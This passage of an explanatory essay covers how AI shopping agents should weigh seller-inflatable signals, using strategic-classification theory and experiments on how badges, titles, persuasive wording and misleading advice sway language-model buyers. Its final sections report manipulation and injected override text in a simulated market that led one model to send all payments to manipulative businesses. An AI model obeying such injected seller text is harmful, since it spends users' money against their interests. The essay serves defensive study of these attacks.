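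| Typical error in payments, all characteristics | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants saw the formula, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference. When the formula was hidden, the two rules' errors differed by 2%, which could be due to chance. Showing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23%, but switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%.

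Participants who couldn't see the formula were bad at guessing it. Only 39% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75% when they could see it. A seller that can send an agent thousands of test queries is probably more like the participants who saw the formula.

The experiment supports robust weights over standard ones more strongly than it supports using phone data at all, though the difference between the two sets of weights was not statistically significant for income alone. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without manipulation, a flat payment to everyone would have been only about 1% less accurate.

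Björkegren and colleagues also simulated dropping the most manipulable measures. This made the rules harder to manipulate but discarded useful information, and their robust rules did better for both income and intelligence.

### Accept-or-reject decisions

A purchase is often a yes-or-no decision, so the agent may need a standard that the signal must meet, as well as a weight to give it. Computer scientists call the study of such decisions "strategic classification". *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a "Jury" that publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases, and a "Contestant" that then decides whether changing its data is worth the money or effort. The Jury wants to judge the original data correctly.

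Hardt and colleagues describe a school that admits children based on the number of books at home, since that number predicts success. Parents can buy books they never read, at a cost that is easy to calculate. For costs with this simple structure, Hardt and colleagues found a fast method that comes as close as desired to the best possible accuracy. For costs in general, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. They also tested the method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong.

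Suppose a product's true score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The user gains $10 for every point above 6 and loses $10 for every point below it. Every seller can add up to 2 points before the cost exceeds its profit on the sale. If the agent accepts scores of 6 or more, sellers with a true score of 4 or more will pass, and the user gains $6 on average. If the agent accepts only scores of 8 or more, only sellers with a true score of 6 or more can pass, and the user gains $8 on average, as much as if the agent could see the true scores. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) makes the general point that when one score and one true cut-off separate good cases from bad, only a standard harsher than the true cut-off can help.

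The agent can use the standard of 8 without committing to it in advance. Sellers with a true score between 6 and 8 all inflate to exactly 8, so the agent is right to accept an 8. Nobody stops at 7, so the agent never has to reject a product it would like to buy. The drawback is that good sellers have to pay for inflation too. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) finds that in several important settings the best approval rule doesn't require commitment to the decision.

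The agent's commitment to its standard matters again if sellers differ in how much they can inflate the signal. Suppose half of them can add 2 points and the other half none. The best standard is then 7, which gives the user $7.50 on average, compared with $7 for a standard of 6 or 8. But a product that shows 6.5 must come from a seller that can't inflate, so it is worth $5 to the user. If the agent made an exception and bought it, other sellers would learn to inflate to 6.5.

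Frankel and Kartik cite 2019 work by Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun on shifting the standard of evidence to reduce manipulation. The best standard to commit to in advance can be harsher or softer than the one that makes the best use of the evidence as it arrives. A softer standard can help when test results are partly random. Suppose poor products score 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and their sellers can add half a point.

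| Standard | Chance of passing without inflation | Chance of passing with inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 69% |
| 7 | 2% | 7% |

Sellers gain most from inflation when the standard is close to what poor products usually score. An agent that already demands strong evidence can discourage inflation by demanding slightly more. If most products are good, the agent may reasonably accept weak evidence, with a standard below 5. It can then discourage inflation by lowering the standard slightly, because most poor products would pass without inflating. In both cases the agent has to commit to the adjusted standard, because that standard no longer makes the best use of the results it sees.

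### If the assumptions are wrong

Frankel and Kartik restrict the agent to linear rules, in which each extra point of the signal counts the same. In lecture slides from 2020, they note that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but linear ones are simpler and easier to commit to. Their model also lets sellers inflate without limit, whereas star ratings stop at five. But they show in a simple example that a lower weight still helps when sellers bunch at the top of a scale.

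They also assume that inflating the signal has no value to the user. If sellers respond to the agent's rule by improving the product, the agent should give the signal more weight to encourage this. If sellers raise prices to cover the cost of inflating the signal, the agent should give it less weight.

The agent's developer also has to know how manipulable each signal is, and few can run an experiment like the one in Kenya. Informed guesses may still help a lot. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, how much they thought Kenyans would change each behavior for money. The answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Yet in simulations in their 2026 appendix, robust rules based on these guesses achieved about 80% of the improvement for income that the measured costs would have brought, though they made almost no difference for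 intelligence.

Underestimating manipulability hurts the user more than overestimating it. If a developer assumes that k is 2 when it is really 1, the weight will be 0.42 and the loss will be 0.37 instead of 0.29. If the developer assumes that k is 1 when it is really 2, the weight will be 0.59 and the loss will be 0.65 instead of 0.46. If k is above about 2.6, a weight of 0.59 leaves the user worse off than ignoring the signal would.

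## When giving a signal no weight beats discounting it

In the model that Frankel and Kartik analyze, the best weight on a signal that sellers can inflate may be very small but is never zero. Ignoring a signal can therefore be justified only by something the model leaves out or by a mistake in applying it. Inflating the signal may take sellers no effort or money, so that it carries no information. The agent may have other evidence that provides the same information. The developer may have misjudged how easily sellers can inflate the signal. Or the agent may be picking the top listing out of thousands, where discounting works differently.

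### When inflation costs nothing

Cheap talk is the clearest case for ignoring a signal. If every seller can have a language model rewrite its description to score 10 out of 10 for free, the agent buys the same product whatever weight it gives the description, including zero. Ignoring the descriptions also means the agent doesn't have to read them or risk exposure to instructions hidden in the text.

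For most signals, inflation is nearly but not completely free. As a signal's manipulability, k, rises, the best weight and the benefit of using the signal both shrink. By Frankel and Kartik's formula, giving the signal its best weight removes 71% of the loss from ignoring it when k is 1, but only 23% when k is 10, 5% when k is 100 and 1% when k is 1,000. Long before inflation is completely free, the benefit may be too small to justify the work of estimating k.

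Even when inflating a signal costs sellers nothing, it does no harm if they all add the same amount, because the agent can subtract it. The signal becomes worthless when sellers of worse products add enough to score as high as sellers of better ones, as happens when every seller reaches the top of the scale.

Something similar has happened to job applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied Freelancer, an online job marketplace where AI tools let applicants write polished, tailored cover letters with little effort. As the tools spread, employers learned less from the letters. The study found no evidence that this changed wages or the overall rate at which employers and freelancers matched. According to the study, the harm could be greater in markets with fewer credible alternatives to the cover letter. An agent with good return data can likewise stop reading descriptions and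 lose little information. An agent without such data is worse off than before descriptions became easy to inflate, but reading them won't recover the lost information.

### When other evidence covers the same ground

Suppose the agent has a star rating with manipulability k and a second signal that sellers cannot change. Let w be the loss if the agent uses only the second signal, on the scale where 1 is the loss from using no signal at all. If the agent puts weight b on the rating and then chooses the best weight for the second signal, the formula becomes

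loss = w(1 − b)² + k²b⁴.

The harm from inflation is still k²b⁴, but the rating adds less because the second signal already supplies part of the same information. Dividing the formula by w shows that the rating should get the same weight as a lone signal with a manipulability of k/√w. If w is 0.1, a rating with a k of 1 should get the same weight as a lone signal with a k of about 3.2.

| Loss if the agent ignores the rating (w) | Best weight on the rating, k = 1 | Loss at the best weight | Loss if the weight stays at 0.59 |
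|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no second signal) | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

The best weight is still above zero in every row. But once w is below about 0.15, a developer who keeps the weight at 0.59, which was right for the rating alone, would do better to ignore the rating. Good independent evidence therefore makes a carelessly chosen discount more dangerous.

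Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Feature Selection*, ask when a decision-maker should drop a manipulable feature. In their model, an organization can change any feature it reports, at a cost that grows with the square of the change. It inflates a feature more when that feature has a larger weight or costs less to change. The decision-maker can drop features, and it can also use ridge regression, which shrinks the weights on the remaining features with a single setting for all of them.

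Every organization in this model inflates a feature by the same amount. A decision-maker who knew the costs could subtract that amount, keep every feature at full weight and lose nothing. Kaur and colleagues study decision-makers who fit their weights to data from before the manipulation and don't subtract the inflation. With one feature, such a decision-maker's loss is again (1 − b)² + k²b⁴, but k now measures uncorrected average inflation rather than differences in inflation between sellers.

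Their first theorem shows that dropping and shrinking features can never fully make up for the missing correction. The second puts an upper limit on the extra error from keeping only some of the features, given the best amount of shrinkage. That limit is the predictive information lost with the dropped features, minus the reduction in harm from manipulation, plus a penalty that grows when the remaining features differ in how easy they are to manipulate. The penalty arises because a single setting can't shrink one feature a lot and another only a little.

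Kaur and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three examples of four features each. In the first, one feature is the most informative but easy to manipulate, another is a less manipulable stand-in for it, and the other two are moderately informative. The best choice is to drop the manipulable feature and keep the other three, although a different set would give more relief from manipulation. In the second example, two features are very easy to manipulate. If they are about equally easy, it is often best to keep both and shrink the weights more. In the third, the best choice switches from keeping all four features to dropping the manipulable one when that feature is easy enough to manipulate and its stand-in tracks it closely enough.

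They then applied the method to Medicare Advantage, in which the US government pays private insurers more for patients with more recorded illnesses. Insurers respond by recording extra or more severe diagnoses, at a projected cost of $40 billion in 2025. For this reason, the government has removed some conditions, including angina and a form of malnutrition, from its payment formula. A recent proposal would exclude the ten groups of diagnoses that contribute most to the problem.

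A simulation tested the proposal on 5,000 patients who had 30 recorded conditions among them, with diagnoses inflated to match patterns seen in real insurers. Dropping five conditions and shrinking the weights on the other 25 reduced the error by about 40% compared with shrinking the weights on all 30. It also did better than excluding the suspect groups. The six suspect groups that appeared in the data were all among the 25 conditions kept. Keeping only 20 conditions, again including some suspect groups, was very slightly better. Choosing conditions by manipulability alone or by predictive value alone did worse.

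The case study shows that giving some features zero weight can help. Its main finding is that a feature should not be dropped just because it is highly manipulable. The outcomes and the insurers' responses were simulated, so the 40% is not an estimate of what Medicare would gain.

Dropping a signal can beat discounting it here because the same discount applies to every signal the agent keeps. In another example from Kaur and colleagues, two signals have a correlation of 0.98. Only the first directly predicts quality, but its manipulability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, while the second's is 0.5. If the agent shrinks both together, the worst-case loss is 0.24. If it drops the first and shrinks the second, the worst-case loss is 0.17. A developer who set the weights separately, at about 0.15 and 0.65, could lower it to 0.13.

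An instruction to "be skeptical of the page" resembles the single setting, since it applies to the adjectives and the battery certificate alike. If a developer can apply only that discount, deleting the adjectives may well be better. A developer who can set a weight for each signal has less reason to delete anything.

A signal may also deserve no weight because rewarding it draws sellers' effort away from improving the product. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes features that cause a good outcome from "spurious" ones that only tend to accompany it. For example, a borrower's income may affect whether they repay a loan, while their education may predict repayment only because their background affects both.

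Suppose headphones that block 25 decibels are always good enough for a commute and those that block less than 20 never are. Between 20 and 25, it depends on how well the cushions seal, which the agent can't see. Makers with better cushions also tend to have better photographs, so the photographs are informative at first. If the agent rewards good photographs, makers will spend money on them. If it ignores photographs and requires 25 decibels, any maker whose headphones start at 20 or more will add 5 decibels if it can afford to. The agent then accepts every good pair and no bad ones.

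Góis and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the hidden factor matters only within a limited range, and everyone can afford to improve enough to leave that range, then some rule that ignores spurious features makes no errors, even if sellers later become willing to spend more. In their simulations, the best weight on the spurious feature fell as budgets for adapting grew, and eventually reached zero. Rules that used the spurious feature lost accuracy when budgets were larger than the developer had expected.

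If makers can afford to add only 3 decibels, the agent will reject some good pairs that start between 20 and 22, and the photographs might have helped to identify them. Góis and colleagues have a weaker result for cases where the hidden factor always matters. A rule fitted to old data has a limited loss if it ignores spurious features and a potentially unlimited loss if it uses them, although ignoring them gives up some information. Because the rule that uses them didn't anticipate manipulation, the result shows that ignoring them is safer than naive trust, but not necessarily better than a well-chosen discount.

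### When the developer misjudges manipulability

Choosing a good discount requires a reasonable estimate of k. With a single signal, ignoring it gives a loss of 1, so a weight of b does worse than ignoring it when (1 − b)² + k²b⁴ > 1, or equivalently when k > √((2 − b)/b³).

| Manipulability the developer assumes | Weight | The weight loses to ignoring once true k exceeds | Ratio of true to assumed k |
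|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full trust) | 1 | 1 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 21 | 2.1 |

Frankel and Kartik published the formula used to calculate these figures, but they did not report the figures themselves. The calculation assumes that inflation is unrelated to quality and that the agent knows the average inflation and subtracts it. The ratio in the last column approaches 2 as k rises. If a signal is very easy to inflate, a developer who underestimates its manipulability by slightly more than a factor of two would have done better to ignore the signal.

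The margin is smaller if either assumption fails. If the agent doesn't subtract the average inflation, and sellers' average gaming ability is twice its spread, a weight of 0.59 does worse than ignoring the signal once k exceeds about 1.2, instead of 2.6. If the agent does subtract it but worse sellers tend to inflate more, with a correlation of −0.5 between quality and gaming ability, the limit is about 2.1.

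The 2020 version of the three-signal simulation by Björkegren and colleagues shows how a sensible method can do worse than ignoring every signal. With the correct costs of manipulation, their robust rule had a squared error of 1.9. When they assumed costs twice as high as the true ones and left out how changing one behavior affects the cost of changing another, the error rose to 10.8, slightly worse than the error of about 10 from ignoring every signal. This was still far better than making no allowance for manipulation, and Björkegren and colleagues present it as evidence that their method reduces risk even with wrong costs.

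Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, prove a harsher result for accept-or-reject rules that a developer can set only once. If the assumed costs differ at all from the true ones, a rule that would be perfect under the assumed costs can perform as badly as guessing, or worse. Their proof uses cases built to make the error as damaging as possible, so most real mistakes will do less harm. They recommend listing every cost that seems plausible and choosing the rule with the best worst-case performance across the list.

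Doubt about k is usually a reason to lower the signal's weight, not to set it to zero. Suppose k is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The expected loss depends on the average of k², which is 13, and the best weight is 0.30. The expected loss is then 0.60, compared with 1 from ignoring the signal. Squaring makes large values of k count for more, so the developer should choose the weight for a k of about 3.6, the square root of 13, rather than the average of 3.

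Even a rough correction for average inflation also helps. In a one-signal example from Kaur and colleagues, average inflation at full weight could be anything from 0.5 to 2.5. If the agent keeps full weight and subtracts the midpoint, its worst-case loss is 1, the same as from ignoring the signal. Halving the weight alone lowers the worst-case loss to 0.64, and also subtracting the midpoint of the remaining inflation lowers it to 0.31.

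A developer who cares only about the worst case should choose the weight for the highest possible k. If k can't exceed 5, that weight is 0.25 and the loss is at most 0.66. If k can't exceed 100, the weight is 0.036 and the loss is at most 0.95. If k has no limit, the loss from any positive weight has no limit either, while the loss from ignoring the signal is exactly 1, so this developer should ignore it.

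Inflation usually has a limit, because most scales have a top. Suppose a ceiling keeps the spread of inflation to at most twice the spread of true quality, and inflation is unrelated to quality. The worst-case rule then gives the signal a weight of 0.2, with a loss of at most 0.8. But if the worst sellers might inflate the most, inflation of that size could reverse the ranking, and the worst-case weight is zero again.

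Björkegren and colleagues criticize using only features with a theoretical connection to the outcome, which they say amounts to a "dogmatic prior" that manipulating a feature costs either nothing or an infinite amount. The criticism is fair when a developer can measure how much a signal changes once purchases depend on it. For a new signal without such measurements, zero may be a sensible starting weight while the developer collects them.

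### When the agent picks the top of many listings

So far the agent has estimated a product's quality, but shopping agents often have to choose one listing out of hundreds or thousands. If the listings have the same price and the agent has only a star rating for each, discounting every rating equally doesn't change how the listings rank. An agent that discounts ratings by 90% then buys the same product as one that trusts them completely, and sellers have just as much reason to inflate them.

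The discount does affect other decisions, such as whether to buy anything or whether a lower price makes up for a lower rating. It can also change the ranking if it differs between listings. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who picks the highest of many uncertain estimates should expect to be disappointed, because the highest estimate is likely to be too high. The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates moving further. If the average score is 5, a score of 9 with a weight of 0.3 becomes 6.2, and a score of 8 with a weight of 0.8 becomes 7.4, so the second listing now ranks higher.

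If the rating is the only evidence, ignoring it means picking a listing at random. Picking the top-rated one can't be worse on average as long as inflation is unrelated to quality, because a better product always has a better chance of having the highest rating. How much picking the top-rated one helps depends on how common extreme inflation is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this problem in the training of language models, but two of its theorems apply to any selection by score. They assume that the score is true quality plus an unrelated error, and that the decision-maker accepts only options scoring above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not especially rare, and quality is much less heavy-tailed, then as the threshold rises, the average quality of what passes eventually falls back to the average of everything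 on offer. If extreme errors are rare enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of what passes instead rises without limit.

Suppose 30% of products are good, and a good product's honest score is 2 points higher than a bad one's. With thin-tailed inflation, the amounts sellers add follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. With heavy-tailed inflation, the chance that a seller adds more than x points is 1/(1 + x)², so one seller in nine adds more than 2 points and one in 121 adds more than 10.

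| Listings the agent chooses from | Share that are good, thin-tailed inflation | Share that are good, heavy-tailed inflation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 30% |
| Top 10% by score | 95% | 61% |
| Top 1% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Top 0.1% | 99.9% | 33% |

When inflation is thin-tailed, a bad product needs 4 points of it to reach a score of 4, while a good product needs only 2, and getting 2 is about 700 times more likely. When inflation is heavy-tailed, a score of 50 requires 50 points of inflation for a bad product and 48 for a good one, which are almost equally likely. An agent that searches more listings gets worse results in the heavy-tailed case because the top scores increasingly come from extreme inflation.

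A heavy-tailed signal does more damage when the agent also has good independent evidence, because the signal can outweigh that evidence. Suppose a laboratory test passes 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones. An agent that ignores the heavy-tailed score and buys any product that passed gets a good one 63% of the time. If it instead adds 1 point to the score for a pass and picks from the top 0.1% of totals, 34% of its choices are good. Reducing the weight on the score to a tenth raises this only to 42%. With so many listings, ignoring the score beats discounting it because a tenth of an enormous inflation still outweighs the test.

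A cap on the score is better than either. If the agent treats all scores of 2 or more as equal and picks at random among the products that reach 2 and pass the test, 94% of its choices are good. The cap also removes any reward for inflating past 2, but more bad sellers would then aim for exactly 2, so the share of good choices would fall below 94%. Kwa and colleagues point out that a cap has a drawback when the true values are heavy-tailed. In their example, capping a trading program's reward removes its incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. Similarly, a shopping agent with a cap couldn't tell an exceptional product from a good one.

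Star ratings can't be heavy-tailed because they stop at five, but counts of reviews, sales or followers have no such limit. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two models that rate text quality were mostly consistent with thin tails. If an agent's scores for descriptions behave similarly, extreme inflation may be less of a concern for those scores than for counts.

Thin tails help only if inflation is unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which only products of middling quality have any error in their scores. Even though extreme errors are rare, the highest scores then all belong to middling products, so strict selection again does no better than chance. If the worst sellers inflate the most, strict selection can do worse than chance. In the adapted descriptions of the headphones, for example, the worst pair, C, has the highest score.

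### What ignoring a signal costs

In the headphones example, the user gains $25 if the agent ignores descriptions. If the agent reads them, the user gains $40 when they are honest and loses $10 when they mislead the agent. If they mislead it with probability p, the user gains 40 − 50p dollars on average. This is less than $25 when p is above 30%, and only then should the agent ignore the descriptions.

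Ignoring sellers' claims mainly hurts people with unusual needs. A return rate may be enough for a typical buyer, but someone who wears a hearing aid or has a very small head depends much more on what the seller says about how headphones fit. An agent may therefore be right to give the same signal no weight for one user and some weight for another, even though sellers inflate it equally for both.

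If the agent can check before buying whether the descriptions are honest, it can get the $40 each time, minus the cost of the check. The check is worth up to $50 × p when p is below 30%, and up to $15 when p is higher. Checking is most valuable when the developer is unsure whether to trust the descriptions and when the stakes for the user are high.

Honest new sellers also lose when an agent ignores descriptions. Suppose a new maker's headphones are worth $140 to this user, but nobody has bought them yet, so they have no return rate. If the average newcomer's headphones are worth $90, the agent expects a gain of only $10 at the usual price of $80 and buys pair B instead. If most agents do the same, the new pair never builds up the sales record that would prove its quality. The agent could accept a free-return guarantee or an independent test from such sellers in place of a sales record.

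If agents ignored everything that comes from sellers, sellers would also lose their reason to disclose. A maker gains nothing by paying for a battery test if agents disregard the certificate along with the adjectives in the listing. Agents should therefore ignore only particular kinds of claim.

| Situation | Best response | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Any seller can make the claim for free | Ignore | The claim becomes checkable, or a false one becomes costly |
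| Inflation is costly and the developer has measured k | Discount | Sellers find a cheaper way to inflate |
| k is uncertain but has a plausible upper limit | Discount as if k were near the limit | The limit is so high that the remaining benefit is trivial |
| k could be far above the estimate, with no known limit | Ignore until there are data on how the signal moves | A ceiling on the scale, if bad sellers don't inflate more |
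| Independent evidence covers most of the same ground | Discount heavily, or ignore if one discount has to fit all signals | A user whose needs the independent evidence doesn't reflect |
| The agent picks the top of many listings by a score without a ceiling | Cap the score, or ignore it if a cap isn't possible | Evidence that extreme inflation is rare and unrelated to quality |
| The claim matters a lot to this user and nothing else covers it | Inspect, or require a free return | The check costs more than the likely mistake |
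| The seller is new and has no record | Inspect, or accept a guarantee | The seller builds up independent evidence |

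## How far seller wording moves AI buyers

When an agent runs on a language model, its developer can't choose how much weight each signal gets, because training has already set those weights. Nobody has written them down, so researchers estimate them by changing one detail of a listing at random and counting how often the model's choice changes.

### Badges, ratings and position

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that shows an agent eight products of the same kind, in two rows of four. The agent reads a screenshot and picks one product for a typical shopper. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and low-stock labels at random, so a label's effect can't be explained by better products getting that label. They repeated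 the experiment with a text-only list, which is closer to what an agent receives through a commerce protocol.

They estimated from the choices how much each feature multiplies the odds that a model picks a product. The table applies these estimates to a product that the model would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
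| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gains the same badge in a text-only list | 58% | 56% | 73% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Gains the same label in a text-only list | 5% | 2% | 9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |

All three models are less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored", but on a web page a seller can still gain by accepting the label in exchange for a better position. Paying to move from the bottom row to the top raises the seller's chance of being chosen from 10% to 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller gains almost nothing.

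The "Overall Pick" badge had a larger effect on all three models in a text-only list than in a visual layout, and Claude Sonnet 4 still strongly favored the first product. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritize price made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, but some of the position effect remained.

Newer models generally did better when one product was clearly the best. When one listing's rating was 0.1 higher and nothing else important differed, GPT-4o failed to pick it 72% of the time and GPT-4.1 failed 15% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4 failed this test 29% of the time, compared with 7% for its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, although Sonnet 4 was far better at spotting a product that was 1% cheaper.

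A model update can also change which products sell. During the study, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. The preview had slightly avoided the top row, but the final version favored it. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although its listing hadn't changed. A weight that a developer measured before an update may therefore be wrong afterwards.

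*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster from the same project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, adds Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro to the models tested. As before, the effect of position differed between models, sponsored labels reduced sales, and platform badges raised them.

The mock shop leaves out much of real shopping. The agents couldn't read reviews, open a second page or go back to compare two products, and they knew nothing about the user. An agent that did these things and knew its user might rely less on a badge.

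### One rewrite by one seller

Sellers can rewrite their product titles, though they can't award themselves an "Overall Pick" badge. In each category, Allouah and colleagues chose one of the eight products at random and asked GPT-4.1 to suggest a title that would appeal more to the AI buyer. They gave GPT-4.1 the product's features and every competitor's sales, and told it not to invent features. They then compared the product's market share over 200 trials with the old title and 200 with the new one.

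The average gain was 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 5.6 for GPT-4.1 and 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the three averages may not really differ. About a quarter of the title rewrites produced a statistically significant gain, in a few cases above 15 points. The rest made no clear difference. If titles had no effect, chance would have produced significant gains in only a few percent of cases.

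In one of the largest gains, described in Columbia Business School's summary of the study, a new title raised a mousepad's share by more than 20 points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer. The new title added the word "large" and moved "waterproof" closer to the front. The old title already included the pad's dimensions and the word "waterproof", so the buyer learned almost nothing new. The same change raised the share by about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and produced no clear gain with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

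Each seller in this test had only one attempt at rewriting its title. A real seller can keep trying, and if a quarter of all rewrites worked regardless of the product, five attempts would succeed at least once 76% of the time. But no rewrite may help some products, which would make repeated attempts less useful. Rivals can also rewrite their titles, and the experiment never let two sellers do so at once.

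### What a sentence is worth in money

Market share is an awkward measure of a cue's strength because it depends on the other products on the page and can't go above 100%. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure cues in money instead. They take two products with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and add one sentence to one product's description. They then raise that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, and ask a model at each step which product it would recommend.

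The cue's price-equivalent is the price premium at which the model picks the product with the added sentence half the time. Suppose a model picks it 60% of the time at a premium of 12% and 40% at a premium of 18%. The price-equivalent is then 15%, halfway between the two premiums.

For each cue, the researchers ran 24 trials at each of eight premiums with each of six product pairs, 1,152 trials in all. They put the product with the cue first in half of the trials, so a model that always picked the first option would choose that product 50% of the time and appear to have no preference between the products. They therefore checked separately for a preference for the first option, and left one small model out of their comparisons because position largely determined its answers.

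Six of the cues won at least 95% of trials when prices were equal, so by win rate they look about equally strong. But their price-equivalents, the price rises they could offset, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On an $80 pair of headphones, that is $1.28 to $17.12. This difference doesn't show up in equal-price trials because the two products are otherwise the same, so even a faint preference decides nearly every trial. A favorable way of stating the return rate won less often at equal prices than a claim that stock was running out, but its price-equivalent was higher and among the largest.

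Some of these premiums may be reasonable. If the claim is true, a pair that 10,000 customers have chosen may well be better on average than one without that record. A premium for the favorable wording of the return rate is much harder to defend. The model read in one listing that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, and in the other that 1 out of 10 returns it. Both sentences state the same fact, so a seller should gain nothing by choosing one over the other.

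Converted into prices, the mock-shop estimates look far larger than the matched-pair figures, but the two aren't comparable. An "Overall Pick" badge in the mock shop would offset a price rise of 92% with Claude Sonnet 4, 65% with GPT-4.1 and 138% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The eight products there differed in many ways, so a 10% price rise reduced a product's odds of being chosen by only 14 to 19%. In a matched pair, price is the only reason to reject the product with the cue, so a small premium matters much more. A developer who wants to know how much a cue affects the agent should measure it in the kinds of choices the agent will face.

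Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, but each result rests on only six pairs, and they warn that their margins of error may be too narrow. They tested the full set of cues only on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They also tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. Most cues had little effect on its choices, but the strongest claims of popularity did change them.

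### Comparison with human shoppers

People respond to badges and best-seller claims too, so part of what matters is how an agent's susceptibility compares with theirs. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 experiments and compared them with human participants. Their software altered web pages before the agent saw them, varying prices, ratings, product order and persuasive sentences, such as appeals to authority.

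The agents responded to these changes far more strongly than people did. Persuasive sentences shifted agents' choices even when the products were otherwise identical. The agents also treated a user's stated preference, such as a tight budget, almost as a fixed rule.

An agent that responds more strongly than a human shopper doesn't always choose worse. For example, a shopper who overlooks a lower price is less sensitive to price than an agent that notices it, and ends up paying more. A stronger response to persuasive sentences is more worrying, because sellers can add them for free.

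The greater sensitivity to order that Cherep and colleagues found is compatible with Wadi and Ma's finding that a low rank puts agents off less than it does people. Cherep and colleagues measured which product an agent chose, while Wadi and Ma's finding is about which listings it looks at. An agent may read the whole list and still favor the first item.

### Misleading advice and outright attacks

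*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on tasks with a known right answer. In the ten shopping tasks, an agent chose among four listings for the same item, such as a cellphone or a vehicle. The listings came from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, and each set included a real scam that the site had later removed. In other tasks, agents had to find a safe download among dangerous websites or choose a safe fix for a piece of code.

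Another model, GPT-5, was told the best choice and acted as an outside adviser, sending the agent suggestions that were either helpful or deliberately misleading. The agent was told that the suggestions came from an outside adviser, but not what the adviser's goal was.

Without advice, the six models succeeded at 67% to 74% of tasks on average. Misleading advice reduced success by 41 percentage points overall and by 46 points in the shopping tasks. Helpful advice raised it by 20 points overall. On these averages, an agent should ignore the adviser if more than about a third of the advice is misleading, because misleading advice lowers success about twice as much as helpful advice raises it. This threshold is close to the 30% at which ignoring descriptions became the better choice in the headphones example.

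Models that did well on their own weren't reliably harder to mislead, and a model that gained little from helpful advice could still do much worse with misleading advice. Helpful advice raised Claude Opus 4.8's average by only 3 points and slightly worsened its shopping results, but misleading advice cut its success at navigating websites by 75 points.

The models could often tell good advice from bad. Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate, from −1 to 1, how much following a suggestion would help with the task. The average rating was positive for helpful advice and negative for misleading advice. Much of the problem therefore seems to be how the models use their judgments, though the judgments themselves also contribute.

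These losses are probably larger than ordinary listings would cause. The adviser knew the right answer, responded to each situation and spoke directly to the agent, whereas a seller writes the same page for every reader. But a seller can test and revise its page. In bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, where the text did come from the seller, buyers were also too ready to believe it.

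Some models resist manipulation much better than others. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft Research released in 2025, businesses tried to win over customers' agents with fake credentials, false claims of popularity and text written to override the agents' instructions. None of these attempts changed Claude Sonnet 4's choices. The override text led GPT-4o to send every payment to the manipulative businesses. Two smaller open models were also vulnerable to the fake credentials and popularity claims. Claude Sonnet 4 still favored the top row and the "Overall Pick" badge in the mock shop, so a model that resists crude attacks can still be swayed by ordinary presentation.

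### What Etsy sellers changed

The experiments measure what a seller could gain by adapting to AI buyers, but not whether sellers do adapt. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes how Kawin Ethayarajh and Giulio Frey studied this question using more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. Etsy sellers had good reason to care about AI readers, because a large share of the site's referral traffic comes from ChatGPT and Etsy was the first platform whose products people could buy there.

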